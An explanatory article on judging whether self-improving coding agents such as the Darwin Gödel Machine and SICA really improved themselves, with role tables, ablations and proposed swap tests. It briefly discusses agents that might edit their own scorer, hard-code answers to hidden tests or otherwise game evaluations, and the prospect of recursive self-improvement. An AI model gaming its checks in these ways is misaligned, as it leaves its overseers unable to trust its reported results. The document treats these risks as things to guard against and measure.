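# How to tell whether an AI agent improved itself or was improved by stronger models and people

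## What it means for an agent to improve itself

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is done or the budget runs out. In a self-improving agent, part of that software changes as a result of the agent's own work, and the changes remain for later tasks. Researchers have built many such agents in the past few years. They usually report success as a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading.

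The higher score doesn't show what caused the improvement. A stronger model may have read the failures and worked out what to fix. People may have added hints to the prompts or repaired the run partway through. Someone may have switched the agent to a newer language model. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* that evaluations in this field typically report one end-to-end gain for one update procedure paired with one agent. That number combines how good the agent already was, how good the updates were, and how well the agent could use them.

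### The agent and the loop

Lin and colleagues write the agent at step t as a pair, Aₜ = (f, Hₜ). The base model, f, is the language model inside the agent, and its weights stay fixed in most of this research. The harness, Hₜ, is everything around the base model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, skills (stored procedures the agent can load) and the control code that determines when to call the model, retry or stop. Many papers call the harness the scaffold.

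In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave the final scorer outside the harness so that a candidate version can't raise its score by editing the scorer. The candidate may still revise its own internal checks. They also ask that changes persist. An agent revises its harness when it learns a reusable procedure and loads it in the next run, but not when it only logs its actions under fixed rules.

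A hypothetical agent repairs bugs in small Python projects. Its base model is Model A. People wrote its first harness, H₀, which has a short prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a file editor. This starting version, called the seed agent, repairs twenty of the fifty bugs it attempts.

The loop begins with Model A and the current harness acting as the executor. They try to fix the fifty bugs and leave a transcript of each attempt. A stronger model, Model B, acts as the diagnoser. It reads the transcripts of the thirty failed attempts and finds that in eleven of them the executor marked the bug as fixed without running the project's tests. Model B also has access to the hidden tests that grade the repairs. These tests are privileged information because the executor has no access to them.

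The improver turns the diagnosis into code. In this example, the improver is the agent itself, Model A inside its latest harness, editing its own source files. It adds a check to the control code that blocks any final answer until the tests have run. The edited agent then attempts the fifty bugs again and repairs twenty-four, up from twenty, so the loop keeps the edit and starts the next round from the edited agent. After ten rounds, the best version, the evolved harness, repairs thirty-two.

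People also contributed to the improvement by writing the seed agent, picking the bugs, deciding which files the improver could edit, and deleting a broken tool after the sixth round.

Real systems differ most in the selection step. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. The improver works from failures on one set and never sees transcripts from the other. Some loops keep only the current version, while others keep an archive and branch from older versions, or combine lessons from several lineages, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

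Selection also makes luck look like progress, because a loop that tries many edits will keep some that scored well by chance. Wei and colleagues bound this error. Suppose a run lasts T rounds, tries at most K candidates per round, and compares each with the current version on m fresh, independent tasks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain by more than √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m). For ten rounds with one candidate each and δ = 0.05, this margin is 46 percentage points with fifty fresh tasks per round and about 10 with a thousand. These are worst-case figures, and actual noise is usually smaller. The bound does not apply to the bug-fixing run, which used the same fifty bugs every time.

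### Taking a gain apart

The invented agent went from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points. Finding out where those points came from means running the loop again with something changed. A swap test replaces one contributor and keeps the rest of the run the same, for instance by letting Model A do the diagnosing in place of Model B. A further run can take away the hidden tests and the repairs by people. In a fixed-improver control, the seed agent writes every change, so that improved agents never become improvers. The results might look like this:

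| Run | Diagnoser | Hidden tests and repairs by people | Writer of the changes | Bugs repaired (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent, no loop | none | no | none | 20 |
| Original run | Model B | yes | latest agent | 32 |
| Swap test | Model A | yes | latest agent | 29 |
| Unaided run | Model A | no | latest agent | 27 |
| Fixed-improver control | Model A | no | seed agent | 25 |

The self-generated gain is the part that remains when no stronger model or human intervention is involved in the loop. Here it is seven bugs, or 14 of the original 24 points. The recursive gain is the part that exists only because improved agents write the later changes. Here it is two bugs (27 minus 25), or 4 points. A score near 50% on fifty tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so only repeated runs or many more tasks could establish a difference that small. The share credited to each source also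 depends on the order in which the sources are removed. For example, removing Model B might lower the score by three bugs if the hidden tests are still available and by none if they have already been removed.

A transfer test puts the finished harness around a different base model, Model C, without any further search. If Model C repairs more bugs with it than with H₀, the changes are useful beyond Model A. This result does not show who wrote the changes, since a harness written entirely by Model B or by an engineer could transfer just as well.

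### From proofs to benchmarks

The hope of building machines that improve themselves is older than language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early practical attempt from the 1980s, revised its own problem-solving rules, but its success was hard to attribute to the program alone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

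*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines self-improvement formally. The machine starts with a program, p, that contains a problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Axioms inside p describe the hardware, the environment, p itself and a utility function, which measures expected future reward. The searcher looks for a rewrite of p and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving p alone. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

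The comparison with "leaving p alone" is stricter than it sounds because an unchanged machine would go on searching, so its utility already includes any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore also better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber can call it globally optimal. However, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory.

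Requiring proof rules out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how the model uses it, and nobody can prove that in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark run. SICA, a coding agent from the same period, also edits its own code and judges the edits by their results. Testing changes instead of proving them made self-modification practical, but it also made it less certain that an improvement came from the machine itself. In Schmidhuber's design, the machine's own searcher produces every rewrite, whereas a good edit from any source raises a benchmark score.

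### Whose change counts as the agent's own

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a "self-induced" update, written Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E). E is a procedure that the agent runs on a set of tasks, using its current weights and harness, to produce a learning signal such as transcripts, critiques, test results or proposed edits. U is the rule that uses this signal and the agent's versions so far (A₁…Aₜ) to make a lasting change to the weights or the harness, so a conversation that only grows longer does not count.

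This definition allows the agent to have help. For weight updates, Ren and colleagues allow "auxiliary model invocations" in building the learning signal, as long as the agent's own behavior generates the underlying data. They are stricter about harness changes, where the agent must execute the procedure that produces the proposed edits, though a "system-level mechanism" may commit them. The bug-fixing agent would plausibly qualify under either wording, even with Model B involved. The definition is a reasonable way to mark out a research field, but a poor way to judge how much of a 24-point gain the agent could have produced alone.

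*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets narrower conditions for autonomous self-improvement. The system must compute each modification itself, which excludes edits by an external agent, and it must not need its source code supplied from outside. The bug-fixing agent fails the second condition because the loop gives it its files. The conditions still allow external inputs such as a reward signal, so it is not clear that they rule out a written diagnosis from Model B. Zhou and colleagues instead record who forms the change: the agent ("Self"), a separate updating role ("Teacher"), or both ("Joint"). They classify the Darwin Gödel Machine as "Joint".

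### Four claims

So "the agent improved itself" can mean at least four things, and they support very different expectations about what happens next.

The most modest claim is that the whole system, helpers included, found a better harness. This only requires the evolved harness to beat H₀ on tasks not used in the search. That may be all that matters to someone who wants a better bug-fixer, but it gives little reason to expect progress to continue without the helpers. If Model B supplies the important diagnoses, the run may stall when Model B can't diagnose the remaining failures, however good the executor has become. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses mixed teams of people and programs as indirect recursive improvement. He adds that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" as long as the scientists themselves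 remain unenhanced.

The claim may instead be that a fixed outside improver found the better harness. Suppose Model B had written all the edits while working in a harness that never changes. Then one system optimized another, which Yampolskiy calls "non-recursive optimization", a term he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects diminishing returns in such cases. The improver is no more able in round fifty than in round one, and by then the easy fixes have been made. A newer Model B could restart progress, but whoever trained it would deserve the credit for that.

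A third possibility is that the model improved its own harness without a stronger helper. Self-Harness is a clear attempt at this, since Zhang and colleagues use the same fixed model as executor and improver, although people still designed the loop, the format of the failure reports and the acceptance rule. If the claim holds, the gain is not limited by a helper's ability, and the method can be used even with the strongest models, for which no stronger helper exists.

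The model's own ability may still limit how much the agent can improve. According to a theoretical result in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), repeated self-modification has diminishing returns if quality has an upper bound and the set of patches the agent can reach stays the same. The agent avoids diminishing returns only if that set keeps growing by enough. The set can grow without new weights. For example, an agent that writes a small script to isolate an unreliable test can then check patches it couldn't check before. Whether an agent can keep making such additions is an empirical question.

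The strongest claim is that the improved agent became better at improving. Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". A rising benchmark score cannot establish this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics review, separates two questions, "Does the system act better?" and "Does the new procedure teach better?" A second robotics review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), says that a yes to the second question requires greater later gains from the same starting points, with matched budgets and independent tests. If the starting points differ, an improver that inherited a better agent could be mistaken for a better improver.

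*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent need not be the one that produces the strongest descendants. For a coding agent, repairing a bug with a clear failing test is a different task from deciding which of thirty failures points to a weakness worth fixing. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that a better coding agent should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own harness is a coding task. That assumption may often be right.

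People care so much about recursive gains because they could compound, and how far they compound depends on their size. Suppose the first edit adds 6 points and, with a fixed improver, each later edit adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 12 points. If improved agents write the edits instead, and each edit adds 80% as much as the one before, the total approaches 30. The recursive gain would be 18 points, but progress would still slow in every round. The gains would stop shrinking only if each edit added at least as much as the one before, and a benchmark capped at 100% could not show that for long.

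Feeding a program its own output doesn't guarantee continued improvement either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. It might become 20% faster after the first pass and another 3% faster after the second, then stop improving after a few passes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that reliably accelerating self-improvement has not been established.

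## Listing every model, person and source of information in a run

Anyone designing a swap test first needs to know who or what contributed to the run, and a paper's title can be a poor guide. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) presents a system under the title "Self Improving AI". The system's executor runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the executor's first harness, reads the record of its attempts and decides what to change. The system can also train gpt-oss-120b's weights, and Claude chooses when and how.

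If "the system" includes Claude, it arguably improves itself. But the executor's own model doesn't diagnose its failures or write its harness. Hebbar and colleagues compare SIA with earlier work in a table that has separate columns for harness edits and weight edits, but none for who makes them. An audit can begin by adding that column.

### Seven roles, three questions

A role table has one row for the seed agent and one for each job in the loop. The diagnoser, improver and executor handle diagnosis, editing and execution, respectively, and scoring means grading the attempts. The search procedure is the outer program that sets how many rounds the run lasts and which earlier versions it keeps. Selection determines which version produces the next one and which one people report at the end.

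For each role, the auditor writes down which model or person fills it, what information it receives, and whether the evolving agent can change it. The same model may appear under several roles, and a role may list more than one model. If the sources don't settle an entry, the auditor should mark it as unknown, because a wrong guess would carry over into every later test.

The table has an information column because an agent can get help without a stronger model. Claude writes SIA's first harness from a description of the task and any reference implementations that come with the benchmark. Without those references, a run with the same models could start from a much worse harness.

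The last column shows whether the agent could change each part, which limits what it can take credit for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this for its own system. The agents may rewrite prompts, tools, memory and control flow, including those of the part that writes the changes. The evaluator, the task data, the base model and the number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. A "no" in this column means that whatever the fixed part contributes came from the people who wrote it. It isn't a defect, because there are good reasons to fix these parts, such as preventing agents from gaming the evaluation.

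### Where to look

Papers usually name the main model in the experiments section but may leave out helpers there. Appendices tend to be more complete. For instance, a table in the appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper lists the editing model and the executing model separately for each benchmark.

The prompts come next, since they contain the information each model received. They may also contradict the main text. Zhang and colleagues' method section describes each Darwin Gödel Machine agent as analysing its own logs, but their appendix assigns that job to a separate model, OpenAI's o1. Similarly, *Self-Harness* has the agent group its own failed attempts into patterns in the introduction, but an "evaluation system" does it in the method section. When two passages disagree, the auditor should go by the prompt or code that actually ran.

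Configuration files can give details that papers leave out, such as the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the time limit, and any fallback model. A search of the code should cover every call to a model, in the evolved harness as well as the seed agent, because an agent can add a model to itself. For example, one workflow that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered makes several attempts at a task and then has another model pick the best. The paper's appendix prints the changes that led to the final agents, so a reader can look up which model the new step calls.

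Someone auditing their own run can also check the provider's bill, which lists every model they paid for during the run, including any they forgot.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to resolve real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and they used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python. The completed table looks like this:

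| Role | Who or what fills it | Information it receives | Can the evolving agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | People wrote it, with a shell tool and a file editor | Location of the code, problem statement, testing framework | Yes, all its code |
| Search procedure | People wrote it: 80 iterations, one new agent in each, and an archive | Scores, and whether each new agent still works | No |
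| Diagnosis | o1 | The agent's code and the log of a failed attempt; on SWE-bench, also the hidden tests | No |
| Editing | The parent agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Its own code and the diagnosis | Harness yes, model no |
| Execution | The new agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot | The task, without the hidden tests | Harness yes, model no |
| Scoring | The benchmarks' tests, on tasks that people chose | The agent's finished code | No |
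| Selection | A formula that people wrote | Scores and number of working children | No |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the seed agent basic so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. Its editor can display or overwrite a whole file but can't work on part of one. A basic starting point is reasonable for a demonstration, but it left some fairly obvious improvements available. The DGM later added viewing by line number and editing by string replacement, which many hand-built coding agents already had. A large gain from this start doesn't show how much the same loop would add to an agent that people had already tuned.

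In each iteration, the search procedure picks a parent from the archive. The parent edits a copy of its own code in response to the diagnosis, and this child then attempts benchmark tasks. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents kept that ability. These agents stay in the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one later.

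The formula for choosing parents favors agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total for the archive. An agent that scores 50% and has three working children gets 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. An agent that scores 20% and has none gets about 0.047. If the archive held only these two, the better agent would be the parent in about 72% of draws. People chose the numbers 10 and 0.5, the archive and the bonus for having few children. The DGM cannot edit any of them, so a good choice of parent is to the credit of its designers.

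They also chose the tasks. Each SWE-bench agent first attempts ten tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt fifty more. An agent that solves over 40% of these sixty and ranks in the archive's top two then gets another 140. The first sixty all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so an edit that helped mainly with other kinds of software had little chance of raising an agent's early score.

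The main result is a rise on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%, in a run that took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark's gain of 16.5 points is a better estimate than the 24 points on the search tasks, because most of the full benchmark's tasks played no part in choosing the winner. The SWE-bench scores may also be somewhat inflated, since they come from tasks that guided the search. Three runs on Polyglot, presumably on the search tasks, averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the improvement there wasn't due to one lucky run.

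The rows for editing and execution matter most for deciding whether the agent improved itself. On SWE-bench, both rows list Claude, which changed a harness and then used it. On Polyglot, Claude wrote the changes and o3-mini used them, an arrangement chosen to speed up iterations and avoid Claude's rate limits. Claude was much better at these tasks, solving slightly more of Polyglot with the unimproved seed harness (32.0%) than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The Polyglot gain is therefore at least partly a case of a stronger coding model building tools for a weaker one.

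The split also weakens the DGM's central assumption that a better coding agent will be better at editing itself. The Polyglot score measures how well a harness works with o3-mini, while the editing depends on how well it works with Claude. An edit that corrects a formatting mistake only o3-mini makes would raise the agent's score, and so its chance of becoming a parent, without making Claude any better at the next edit. The SWE-bench runs avoid this mismatch because the same model does both the benchmark tasks and the editing.

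### SICA

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) claim to remove the distinction between the agent that makes improvements and the agent that does the tasks. They contrast their agent, SICA, with Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), an earlier system in which a separate "meta-agent" rewrites the agent that does the tasks. In SICA, the best agent so far produces the next version.

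| Role | Who or what fills it | Information it receives | Can the evolving agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | People wrote it, with file and shell tools, sub-agents and an overseer | Problem statement, open files, directory tree | Yes |
| Search procedure | People wrote it: 15 iterations and an archive | Earlier agents and their results | Not listed as editable |
| Diagnosis | The best agent so far, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) and o3-mini | The archive, including the best and worst results | Harness yes, models unclear |
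| Editing | The same agent, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | Its code and the chosen improvement | Harness yes, models unclear |
| Execution | The new agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) and o3-mini | The task | Harness yes, models unclear |
| Scoring | Benchmark graders, plus measures of cost and time | The answer, dollars and seconds | Unclear for two benchmarks inside the agent's codebase |
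| Selection | A formula that people wrote | Score, cost and time | Not listed as editable |

Most of SICA runs on "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2)", which is another name for the model that the DGM used. But SICA's "reasoning agent" runs on o3-mini, so the table has a second model in several rows. Whether this matters depends on what the reasoning agent does during self-improvement.

Robeyns and colleagues publish a trace of one improvement round that helps to show which model did which work. One sub-agent first compares earlier versions of the agent and looks at the problems on which they did best and worst. It twice consults the reasoning agent, which runs on o3-mini, before recommending what to build. A second sub-agent writes the code, debugs it and gets its tests to pass, and a third checks the result. So o3-mini took part in the diagnosis, although Claude did the programming.

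It's hard to say how much those consultations contributed. One cost 9 cents, while the sub-agent that wrote the code cost $4.34, but cost may badly understate their influence. Robeyns and colleagues found it difficult to get the agent to think of modifications that were both new and feasible, and they report that poor early ideas often lowered the quality of later ones. If the loop lacks good ideas, brief advice about what to build could affect the rest of the run. Putting Claude in the reasoning agent's place, with everything else unchanged, would test this directly.

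The second model, o3-mini, played an even larger part in a separate experiment on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In many runs, the main agent handed the problem to o3-mini. The agent system averaged 76% across the two benchmarks at the start and improved little. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, so the harness may have been lowering its scores.

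SICA's claim to have merged improver and executor still holds in a useful sense, because the same two models together do both jobs and o3-mini is part of the agent in the way a tool is. But the results don't establish that Claude alone can find and make these improvements.

The overseer, another language model, checks on the running agents every 30 seconds by default. It can send them advice or cancel one that seems stuck. Its prompt includes instructions for the improvement rounds. For example, if an agent tries to test a new tool through its own running code, the overseer should tell it to start a fresh copy or write a test script. An engineer presumably learned this by watching agents fail. The overseer passes this advice to the agent during the run, so an audit that counted only human interventions would miss it.

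A figure caption describes SICA's starting agent as the minimal code needed for self-improvement, but the main text calls it "sophisticated" and lists a coding agent, a problem-solving agent and a reasoning agent, along with the tools and overseer. The list is the better basis for the table. People had built far more structure into SICA's starting agent than into the DGM's, although its file editing was just as crude and could only overwrite whole files.

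SICA's score on fifty randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%, in a run that cost about $7,000. The agent scored 27% at iteration 13, 53% at iteration 14 and 51% at iteration 15. Reporting the highest of sixteen scores on the same fifty tasks can overstate the improvement somewhat, but the last two scores are so far above 17% that noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Scores on LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming, rose from 65% to 71%.

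The time limit in the scoring row explains some of the SWE-bench gain. SICA had five minutes per problem, which Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge probably made the initial scores lower than one would expect from the model. They attribute much of the early improvement to faster file editing and lower cost. An agent that starts finishing in time may solve more problems without getting better at working out the right fix. That is still an improvement under the rules of this run, but part of it might disappear with a longer time limit.

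The formula for choosing the best agent also rewards speed and economy directly. For each problem it computes

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

with cost and time capped at those limits, and it halves U if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solved every problem but spent $10 and nearly 300 seconds on each would get about 0.5. So would one that failed every problem instantly and for free. No real agent was near either extreme, but the example shows that "best" here doesn't just mean "solves the most problems".

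Seventeen percent of fifty tasks is eight and a half tasks, so the reported accuracy must involve partial credit, an average over repeated attempts, or fewer than fifty graded tasks. An auditor who wanted to reproduce the gain would need to know which, and could find out only from the code.

### Six systems compared

People designed the starting point and the search procedure in all six systems below. The systems differ in who diagnoses problems, makes edits and executes tasks. ADAS separates these roles most clearly, with one agent making improvements and another doing the tasks. Each Self-Harness run uses a single model (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or GLM-5) for both editing and execution. *SelfSearch* (2026) introduces an agent that learns from records of its earlier attempts to modify itself, including the code changes and check results, and never sees benchmark scores during the search.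 Hyperagents have a "task agent" and a "meta agent" in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite both.

| System | Diagnosis | Editing | Execution | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Fixed meta-agent | Fixed meta-agent | Separate target agent | Fixed procedure using benchmark results |
| DGM | o1 | Parent agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | New agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) or o3-mini | Fixed formula |
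| SICA | Best agent so far, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) and o3-mini | Same agent, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | New agent, with both models | Fixed formula |
| Self-Harness | The agent or the "evaluation system" (descriptions differ) | The executor's model in its current harness | The same model | Fixed acceptance rule |
| SelfSearch | The agent, from records of earlier self-modification | The agent | The same agent, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | No benchmark scores used |
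| Hyperagents | Editable meta agent | Editable meta agent | Task agent in the same program | Fixed formula in the main experiments |

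## Testing what a separate diagnosing model contributes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), OpenAI's o1 only diagnoses failures. That could account for a large share of the result, because identifying a missing feature may be most of the work of designing it. A competent coding model can usually build a feature once someone has described it, such as letting the DGM's crude first file editor show a range of lines and replace a single string. It may be harder to read a long log of a failed attempt, full of ordinary mistakes, and conclude that the editor needs work rather than the prompt or the testing routine.

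Implementation also matters, though. Zhang and colleagues report that different versions of the same finer-grained editing tool can perform very differently. The diagnosis could therefore account for most of an improvement or only a small part of it, and only an experiment can show which.

### What o1 does in each iteration

On SWE-bench, o1's prompt includes the agent's code, the log of its failed attempt, the GitHub issue and the patch the agent submitted. It also includes the hidden tests, which are privileged information, and their results.

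In its five-part reply, o1 summarizes the log, lists possible improvements, picks one, works out how to build it into the existing code, and writes it up as a GitHub issue that a software engineer could implement. The program passes the implementation advice and the issue to the coding agent as its task, so Claude, which does the editing, starts with a feature that o1 has already chosen and partly designed.

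People contributed to the diagnosis too, because they put design advice in the prompt, such as making tools work on any repository and avoiding "while True" loops. The prompt also includes advice against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. That advice would probably have steered o1 away from the compulsory test run in the earlier bug-fixing example. An experimenter who replaces o1 but keeps this prompt gives the new diagnoser the same advice. This is the right way to compare two models, but it doesn't measure how much the advice contributes.

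### The defence of the o1 step

Zhang and colleagues say they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available. They see "no fundamental limitations" that would stop the DGM from analysing its own performance. That is probably right, since Claude can also read a log and write an issue. But if o1 did reason better, the score would probably have been lower with Claude in its place, and we can't tell from this how much lower.

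They also considered whether an agent could score well by hard-coding answers to the hidden tests. They inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized tests, and they point out that the improvements transfer to another benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed agent, and hard-coded fixes for Django issues could not have produced that gain.

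However, hidden tests can help without anyone memorizing them. Suppose they show that a patch fixed the reported case but broke two related ones. The diagnoser might then propose that the agent always look for related cases before it finishes. This is a general improvement that would pass a manual inspection and could transfer to Polyglot, but it came from information that the agent never had. Transfer also can't show whether an idea came from o1 or Claude, because a good idea transfers whichever model proposed it.

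A run without o1 would settle more. Zhang and colleagues compare four versions of the DGM:

| Version | What differs from the full DGM | Is o1 removed? | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Nothing | No | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Without open-ended exploration | Only the latest working agent stays | Not according to its description | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Without self-improvement | The seed agent makes every edit | Not according to its description | 39.0% | 28.0% |
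| Greedy | The best agent is always the parent | Not according to its description | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The pseudocode for the first three versions has a single "modify" step and doesn't mention diagnosis. But according to the appendix, a separate model diagnoses the chosen agent in every iteration, and the descriptions of the other versions don't mention removing that step. Zhang and colleagues' later work on hyperagents also describes the DGM without self-improvement as relying on a fixed, handcrafted step that produces the instructions. If o1 was present in all four versions, the table shows what the archive, the choice of parent and the improved editors added, but not what o1 added.

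Zhang and colleagues have published the models' output logs from their experiments, so an auditor could learn a little more without rerunning them. For each change that led to the winning agent, the auditor could compare o1's proposal with Claude's code and mark which design decisions the proposal already contained. This would show what o1 supplied, but not what Claude would have proposed without o1.

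### The closest thing to a run without o1

The hyperagents paper is more critical of the o1 step than the original paper. In it, Zhang and colleagues call this instruction step a bottleneck on the DGM's capacity for self-improvement. Hyperagents omit this step. A hyperagent's meta agent gets the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, so it has to decide for itself what to change.

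Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on Polyglot five times, using the same model settings and number of iterations as the DGM. The median score on the search tasks rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.0% to 38.0% for the final score. On the full benchmark it rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points, compared with a gain of 16.5 points for the DGM.

This result supports the claim that an agent can do without a separate diagnosis step, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that step because several other things changed. The seed agent started lower on the full benchmark, the meta agent could rewrite its own procedure, and the formula for choosing parents was different. The meta agent also began with an editor that could view line ranges and replace strings. The DGM had to discover those features on SWE-bench, so people may have supplied in advance some of what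 o1 had to diagnose.

The same paper has evidence that the diagnosis instructions matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tried the original DGM on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Its median test score was 0.0 on both. When they rewrote the instruction step by hand for each task, the medians rose to 0.590 and 0.348.

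The paper-review comparison probably overstates how much insight the new instructions contained. The seed agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and one formatting hint could have closed much of the gap. The original DGM's confidence interval also reaches 0.510, so some of its runs did much better than the median. Even so, the human-written part of the diagnosis step had a large effect.

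### Four swap tests

Separate reruns of the DGM, each with one change, would measure o1's contribution directly.

**One test is to have the executor's own model do the diagnosis.** On SWE-bench, Claude would receive the same prompt that o1 received, including the hidden tests. If the final score stays near 50%, the run didn't need a separate reasoning model. If it falls to 40%, o1 contributed about 10 points in this loop. Self-Harness already has a single model analyze its own failures. On Polyglot the test needs two versions, because o3-mini attempts the tasks while Claude edits the code, and either could do the diagnosis.

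**Withholding the hidden tests** keeps o1 as the diagnosing model but gives it less information, preferably in stages. The experimenter first removes the test code, then the detailed results, leaving o1 with only the fact that the attempt failed. If the score drops when the test code is removed, o1 was probably using the code to infer what a correct fix required. If the score drops only when the results are removed, the error messages were the useful part. Even the last stage leaves some privileged information, because the hidden tests determine which attempts count as failures. Removing that too would require the agent to judge its own attempts.

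**The experimenter can replace the diagnosis with a random or generic suggestion.** These need separate runs because they test different things. For the random version, the experimenter assigns o1's proposals from the original run to the wrong agents, so Claude receives a well-designed feature unrelated to the failures in the log. The experimenter should discard proposals for features that an agent already has, since they would waste iterations and make the real diagnoses look better than they were. If the score holds up, o1's general knowledge of what coding agents need was enough, and reading the logs added little. The generic version tells Claude only to improve some part of the code. If that works as well as the real diagnoses, Claude's own ideas and the selection of good results over 80 attempts can explain the gain.

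**One test sends the diagnosis to an unimproved editor.** This is the fixed-improver control with o1 still diagnosing. The drop in score measures how much the improved agents contributed by turning diagnoses into better code. The DGM without self-improvement appears to be this test. It kept 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so roughly 60% of the gain didn't require an improved editor. That 60% still includes the contributions of o1, Claude's ordinary coding ability and the selection procedure, and separating them would take the other three tests.

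Most of these tests would be affordable on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaluating one agent on sixty Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $5, compared with $350 for sixty SWE-bench tasks with Claude. Evaluating 80 agents on Polyglot would therefore cost about $400, plus the cost of diagnosis and editing.

Each test needs repeated runs. If every version's scores have the same standard deviation as the DGM's on Polyglot, 2.3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2.3 × √(2/3), or about 1.9 points. The difference would have to exceed about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. A measured difference of 3 points would need about six runs of each version to be significant.

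### How well models diagnose failures

A diagnosing model can help only if the failures contain a lesson for the agent, and often they may not. Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which an agent builds a playbook of lessons from earlier tasks. On Toolathlon, a varied benchmark of tool use, agents using ACE did not consistently do better than agents that didn't adapt.

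The experiment didn't show why, so Hu audited 74 frequently failed tasks using the benchmark's internal files and the agents' transcripts. All 74 reports list problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also list a well-supported fault in the agent. In the other 39 cases, a diagnoser looking for a fault in the agent would have had no well-supported answer. These numbers don't estimate how much of Toolathlon is defective, because Hu selected tasks that agents often failed.

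The DGM's prompt doesn't allow for such cases. It requires one improvement from every failed log and states that the environment setup has already been handled, so o1 would have to propose a change even if the task were faulty. That change might still be useful despite being suggested for the wrong reason, and the random-suggestion test would show how often that happens.

Hu also tested whether the part of the system that writes the lessons could learn from experience. In two versions of ACE, Hu gave it a memory that lasted across episodes. Neither version reliably beat its baseline on AppWorld, a benchmark with related tasks and recurring interfaces. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

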